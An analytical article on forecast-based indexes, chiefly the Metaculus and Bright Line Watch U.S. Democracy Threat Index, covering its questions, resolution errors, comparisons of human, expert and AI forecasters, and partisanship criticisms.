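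Part of what a China index would have covered can already be measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines AI models' results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. A statistical model uses these results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so nobody sets the weights by hand, though Epoch AI still chooses the benchmarks. The scale shows how far apart the best Chinese and American models are now. A forecast index could add predictions of how that gap will change, and could include things that benchmarks don't test, such as chip supply.

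A measured index changes when there are new test results, whereas a forecast index can move without any news. Anyone with access to the models can also rerun the tests behind a measured index.

Forecasters can predict a measured index directly. In June 2026, 109 Metaculus forecasters were predicting the highest score any model would reach by 31 August on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of AI test results. Metaculus can resolve that question by looking up the score, so the forecasters find out whether they were right about the combined number itself. The diffusion index could work the same way if its creators fixed a formula for combining published adoption statistics, calculated its past values and asked people to forecast its 2029 value. Readiness would be harder to forecast this way because few published statistics measure whether laws work or labs cooperate.

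## The U.S. Democracy Threat Index: results and disputes

The U.S. Democracy Threat Index covers shorter periods than the two AI indexes, where most questions can't resolve until around 2030. By August 2026, almost a third of the Democracy Threat Index's questions for 2025–2026 had resolved Yes.

The questions come from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists at Dartmouth and other universities that has monitored American democracy since 2017. According to Metaculus, the 39 questions cover electoral integrity, political rights, civil liberties, the rule of law, institutional checks and balances, and the integrity of public information. Each question belongs to a principle that the group already asks about in its surveys. For example, Bright Line Watch pairs the principle that losing politicians concede defeat with a question about whether two or more losing candidates for governor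 or senator in competitive races will refuse to concede.

Forecasters answer separately for 2025–2026 and 2027–2028. The organisers also retroactively filled in answers for 2021–2022 and 2023–2024 to show how often such events happened before. Of the $10,000 in prizes, $7,500 rewards accuracy from 12 December 2025 onward. The other $2,500 depends on snapshots of the forecasts taken around the time of Bright Line Watch's surveys, so the organisers can compare forecasters with political scientists.

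Published counts of the index's questions differ. Metaculus lists 40 questions, but one of them, on how experts will rate American democracy, doesn't count towards the index. The blogger Scott Alexander counted 153, probably by counting each period's version of a question separately. Four periods of 39 questions would make 156, but some questions don't apply to every period. For instance, one asks whether the loser of a presidential election will concede, and there was no such election in 2021–2022.

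Sources also differ on the launch date. The questions opened on 11 September 2025, and a Bluesky post shared by Metaculus (2025) announced the index six days later. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025), on the September 2025 survey, already described the index as new. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), on the July 2026 survey, gives the launch date as 11 December 2025, which must mean the start of the prize tournament.

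### Eleven events by August 2026

The July 2026 report lists 37 possible events for 2025–2026, and 11 of them had happened by August. Those 11 include pardons or commutations for at least ten people affiliated with the president, federal investigations of at least five leading universities, a court holding part of the executive branch in contempt, and new limits on voting passed by Congress. The average for the period will therefore be about 30% even if no other listed event happens. Forecasters gave each remaining event at most a 45% chance.

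Four of the 11 happened before the prize tournament began. Of the seven that resolved Yes afterwards, five were the ones forecasters had rated most likely. The other two had forecasts of 13% and 7%.

The 13% question was whether a cabinet agency would award a firm a benefit worth $100 million after related spending of $1 million on a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president. The Department of Homeland Security gave GEO Group a contract worth more than $100 million, without competing bids, after the company donated $1 million to a political fund linked to Trump. The 7% question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Nancy Lacore, the former Chief of Navy Reserve, counted because she filed to run for the House of Representatives on 20 January 2026, less than six months after leaving active duty.

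Moving both forecasts to 100% adds 1.8 expected events, or about 5 points on an equal-weight average of 37 questions. The forecasts were low mainly because forecasters were slow to notice that the events had happened. Lacore's candidacy was public in January, but the forecast was still 7% when Metaculus resolved the question about half a year later. Someone has to keep checking whether each of the index's 39 detailed questions has already been answered, and a prize for accuracy evidently didn't ensure that anyone did.

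Metaculus annulled two other questions. One was about the approval of a $5 billion merger after spending linked to the president. Its criteria misstated the roles of the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission, and resolving it would have required information that isn't public. The other, about federal military deployments in three or more large metropolitan areas, was resolved Yes by mistake before Metaculus annulled it and relaunched it in July. A false Yes on one question can raise the index by up to 2.7 points. Including the two overlooked events, there were four faulty or late resolutions among 39 questions in less than a year.

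It is too early to tell whether forecasters were too pessimistic, because most questions can't resolve No until the period ends on 31 December. Forecasts for the period fell during 2026, partly because less time remained. To adjust for the time left, Bright Line Watch assumed a constant hazard and converted forecasts into the risk per 100 days. By that method, a 45% forecast is a risk of about 15% per 100 days on 1 January, with 364 days left, and about 34% on 11 August, with 142 days left.

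After this adjustment, most forecasts had stayed roughly level since January. The exception was the question about the DOJ investigating or prosecuting a high-profile member of the opposition, where the adjusted risk rose. Bright Line Watch left out seven questions tied to the election cycle, which makes sense because events such as a candidate refusing to concede can happen only around an election.

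### AI forecasters as fact-checkers

Both overlooked events were discovered because Bright Line Watch compared the Metaculus community with three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. All three have done well against human forecasters. Preseen, for example, came third among more than 1,200 human and AI entrants in Metaculus's Spring 2026 tournament.

Preseen gave the military question 100% and FutureSearch gave it 99%, both citing Lacore's candidacy. Mantic gave it 24% and didn't mention her. FutureSearch gave the contracts question 92%, citing the GEO Group award, while Preseen gave it 97% based on other contracts. The merger question was annulled after Preseen and FutureSearch pointed to earlier deals, such as Capital One's purchase of Discover, that might already have met its criteria.

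They also raised what look like false alarms. Preseen gave a 98% probability that a state had repealed its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Metaculus forecasters gave 3%. FutureSearch gave an 85% probability to the administration altering or delaying a major economic statistic, compared with 25% on Metaculus. In four such cases, Bright Line Watch judged the evidence too weak to recommend a Yes.

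The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 for 2025–2026, but 0.88 for 2027–2028. The forecasts agreed more about the later period because nothing in it had happened yet, so these disputes about whether an event already counted couldn't arise.

The 0.88 correlation overstates their agreement about the future, though. It includes events that had already happened in 2025–2026, many of which both sides expected to happen again. Without those, the correlation is 0.65. Some of the remaining gaps are large. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 66% chance that in 2027–2028 the president's net worth would reach four times its earlier value, while the AI forecasters gave between 14% and 31%.

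### Forecasters against political scientists

Bright Line Watch had a reason to look beyond its own experts, who had overestimated threats to democracy in earlier surveys. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, by the political scientist Andrew Little, examined 69 events from those surveys that would clearly have been bad for democracy. The experts gave them an average probability of about 45%, but only 22% happened. The forecasts were most misleading in the middle of the scale. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened, while 13 of the 16 above 75% did.

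Bright Line Watch now uses this record to adjust expert forecasts. In September 2025, the adjustment lowered the experts' forecast for a suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) from 50% to 14%. Little found that using the median and the adjustment together reduced the mean squared error to 0.10, from 0.20 for individual forecasts. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. He seems to have tested the adjustment on the same events he used to create it, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

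The September 2025 report compared adjusted expert forecasts with those on Metaculus for ten events in 2025–2026. The median difference was 9 percentage points. It discussed five of the events in detail, and the outcomes up to August 2026 are now known:

| Event in 2025–2026 | Experts, adjusted | Metaculus | Happened by August 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOJ leaders override procedures to pursue a critic of the president | 41% | 67% | Yes |
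| Government tries to revoke citizenship for conduct after naturalisation | 53% | 60% | Yes |
| A current or former citizen goes to a prison abroad | 41% | 23% | No |
| An official orders law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 53% | 63% | No |
| Administration alters or delays a major economic statistic | 65% | 59% | No |

Metaculus was closer to the outcome on four of the five events. This is weak evidence in favour of the forecasters, because two of those leads are small and the last three events could still happen before the year ends.

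They did worse at predicting the experts' ratings. Metaculus forecasters expected the experts to rate American democracy at 50 out of 100 at the end of 2025, and Mantic predicted 52. The actual rating was 60, according to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), though experts who answered after the US raid on Venezuela on 3 January gave a rating of 56. Low participation may be part of the reason for the error, since Metaculus' *How will Bright Line Watch experts rate US democracy* (2025) had only four forecasters at one point. In August 2026, forecasters again expected a fall, from 60 in July to 51 by the end of the year.

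### Attempts and successes

Many of the index's questions are about attempts to do something undemocratic, whether or not they succeed. For example, an announced investigation of an opposition leader counts in full even if it never leads to a conviction. For six questions, Bright Line Watch therefore asked experts, Preseen and FutureSearch what would happen after an attempt. The chance of a successful attempt is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds.

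The index gives the same weight to an effort to keep an opposition candidate off the ballot and a losing candidate's refusal to concede, but the experts thought the first was much more likely to succeed. They gave a ballot effort in 2026 a 74% chance of at least partly succeeding, and a losing candidate who refused to concede a 27% chance of overturning the result or leaving the seat unfilled. Bright Line Watch thinks the 27% estimate is probably too high.

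What counts as success also matters. If the DOJ announces an investigation of a leading Democrat in 2027–2028, the experts see a 79% chance of charges but only a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. Bright Line Watch counts charges as success, since facing a trial is damaging in itself, and arrives at an overall chance of 39%. Counting only convictions would bring it down to about 3%. (These conditional figures are rough. FutureSearch forgot in one case to assume that the attempt had happened, and some experts may have done the same.)

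Counting attempts is reasonable for an index of threats, because a failed prosecution of one critic can still frighten others. But the index can be high even if forecasters expect the attempts to fail.

### The case for the index

Alexander makes the best-developed argument for the index in *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wanted to check whether his own fears about Trump were exaggerated. Older democracy ratings rely on expert opinion, which he doubted would persuade a sceptic. With the index, anyone can read the questions and make forecasts.

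He also values probabilities because they change before events happen. A forecast can distinguish a country with a 10% chance of cancelling its next election from one with a 50% chance, even when the record of past events shows only that both held elections.

Alexander's example of what the index can reveal is the forecast for 2027–2028. It peaked at 47% in November and December 2025, started falling in mid-December, and had settled at 39% when he wrote, a drop of about three expected events. The approaching deadline can't explain the fall, since the period hadn't begun. He suggests that forecasters were reassured by the November elections, which ran smoothly and went badly for Trump's preferred candidates, or by a grand jury's refusal to indict Letitia James, the New York attorney general and a Trump opponent.

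Another possible cause, which he doesn't discuss, is that prize scoring began on 12 December, just as the index began to fall. The money may have drawn in new forecasters or made existing ones more careful. However, the experts' rating of American democracy rose from 54 to 60 between September and late December, which supports the idea that informed opinion really had improved. Both causes could have contributed, and the headline number doesn't show how much each did.

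### Coordinated voting

Alexander's first worry is that a hundred Democrats could join Metaculus and enter the most pessimistic forecasts they can. Metaculus told him that it has good security and that extreme forecasts shift a median less than a mean.

The median resists manipulation by small groups. Alexander mentions a question with 86 forecasters and a forecast of 3.5%. If all 86 had forecast 3.5% and 20 newcomers entered 99%, the mean would jump to about 22% while the median stayed at 3.5%. But a hundred newcomers would outnumber the original forecasters and move the median to 99%. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, fewer might be enough. Protection against the attack Alexander describes therefore depends on Metaculus detecting the accounts, and outsiders can't check how well it does that.

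He would prefer a real prediction market, where other traders could profit by betting against the attackers. Failing that, he would like some of the questions copied to the markets Polymarket and Kalshi, because a sudden gap between the sites would reveal an attack. He also thinks nobody would bother to attack the index now, because so few people care about it.

### Choosing questions after the fact

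The choice of questions troubles him more. The two questions about favours for companies mention spending on a cryptocurrency linked to the president, a route to influence that he so far associates only with Republicans. The index would have missed a real form of corruption if this had been left out, but including it raises the question of whether the authors searched as hard for forms more typical of Democrats.

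This example has had little effect so far. The contracts question resolved Yes because of donations to a political fund, a route open to either party, and Metaculus annulled the merger question. The general problem remains, and it is worst for the backfilled years, because the authors wrote the questions in 2025, when they knew what had happened since 2021. They may have found new dangers more interesting to ask about than things that had already occurred, which would make the earlier years look safer than a list written in 2021 would have. Alexander therefore draws no conclusion from the rise between the backfilled periods and the present.

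He expects the bias to fade if the list stays fixed, because authors in 2025 couldn't tailor their questions to the politics of 2035. The researchers hope to use the index under later presidents, according to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag*. But a fixed list will miss threats nobody foresaw in 2025, and adding them would give the authors another chance to be selective. Alexander asks for a published policy on new questions, which would at least make such changes easier to judge.

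Readers of Astral Codex Ten disputed what should count as a threat. One described a county race in which a court ordered a Republican off the ballot for failing a residency requirement, before an appeal reversed the order on procedural grounds. The reader thought the removal would have been legally correct. People can disagree about whether an event was bad for democracy even when precise criteria make it clear that the event happened.

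### The charge of partisanship

A commenter called Larks made a harsher version of this criticism under Metaculus's prize announcement. Larks called Bright Line Watch a group of left-wing academics, some of whom had worked for Democrats, and accused it of listing things the Trump administration might do while leaving out questions that would embarrass Democrats. Larks also objected that the question of whether DOJ leaders overrode normal procedures to protect the president's family was scored No for the Biden years, despite the plea deal offered to Biden's son and whistleblowers' claims that prosecutors had stalled the case. Larks also pointed out that a bar showing a Yes under Biden was shorter than one showing 40% under Trump.

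Metaculus explained that the site draws all resolved bars at the same height, whether Yes or No, which answers the last complaint. It promised to reconsider the word "nonpartisan". It defended Bright Line Watch by noting that the group had harshly criticised the Biden administration, that outlets such as Fox and the *Daily Mail* cite its work, and that its experts had rated democracy less harshly than the public did during Trump's first term.

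That record makes it less likely that the group is simply hostile to Republicans, but it doesn't show that the 39 questions are balanced. Metaculus's reply also didn't address the plea deal. Larks showed that one answer is open to dispute, and changing it could move the index for one backfilled period by about 2.6 points. The authors' politics are a reason to check the list, but Larks didn't supply the missing questions needed to see how much a fairer list would differ. The bar chart complaint was even about a question that had counted against the Biden years.

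Bright Line Watch also turned down four AI alerts, three of them about the Trump administration. Accepting them would have raised the count of threats, so the rejections are some evidence that the group doesn't resolve questions to make Trump look bad. But the more serious charge is about which questions it wrote. A good test would be to have conservative political scientists write their own list and see whether it gave a similar picture.

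### The missing headline number

Bright Line Watch's July 2026 report does not give the index's value. It reports how many events have happened and discusses forecasts question by question. It averages the AI forecasters' probabilities for 2027–2028 (42% for FutureSearch, 34% for Mantic and 31% for Preseen) but gives no matching average for Metaculus.

The July report suggests that the people who wrote the questions use the index mainly as an organised set of forecasts. This is limited evidence, because it is only one report and Bright Line Watch (2026) surveyed experts again in October. Bright Line Watch also needs a summary number less than most readers do, since its experts already rate democracy from 0 to 100. The single number has been more useful to an outsider like Alexander, who wanted a quick check on his own impressions.

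In August 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave 12 of the 38 events for 2027–2028 a better than even chance. Nine of those 12 had already happened in 2025–2026, and those nine contributed about 19 points to the average. If the index was still near the 39% that Alexander saw, almost half of it came from forecasters expecting recent events to happen again.
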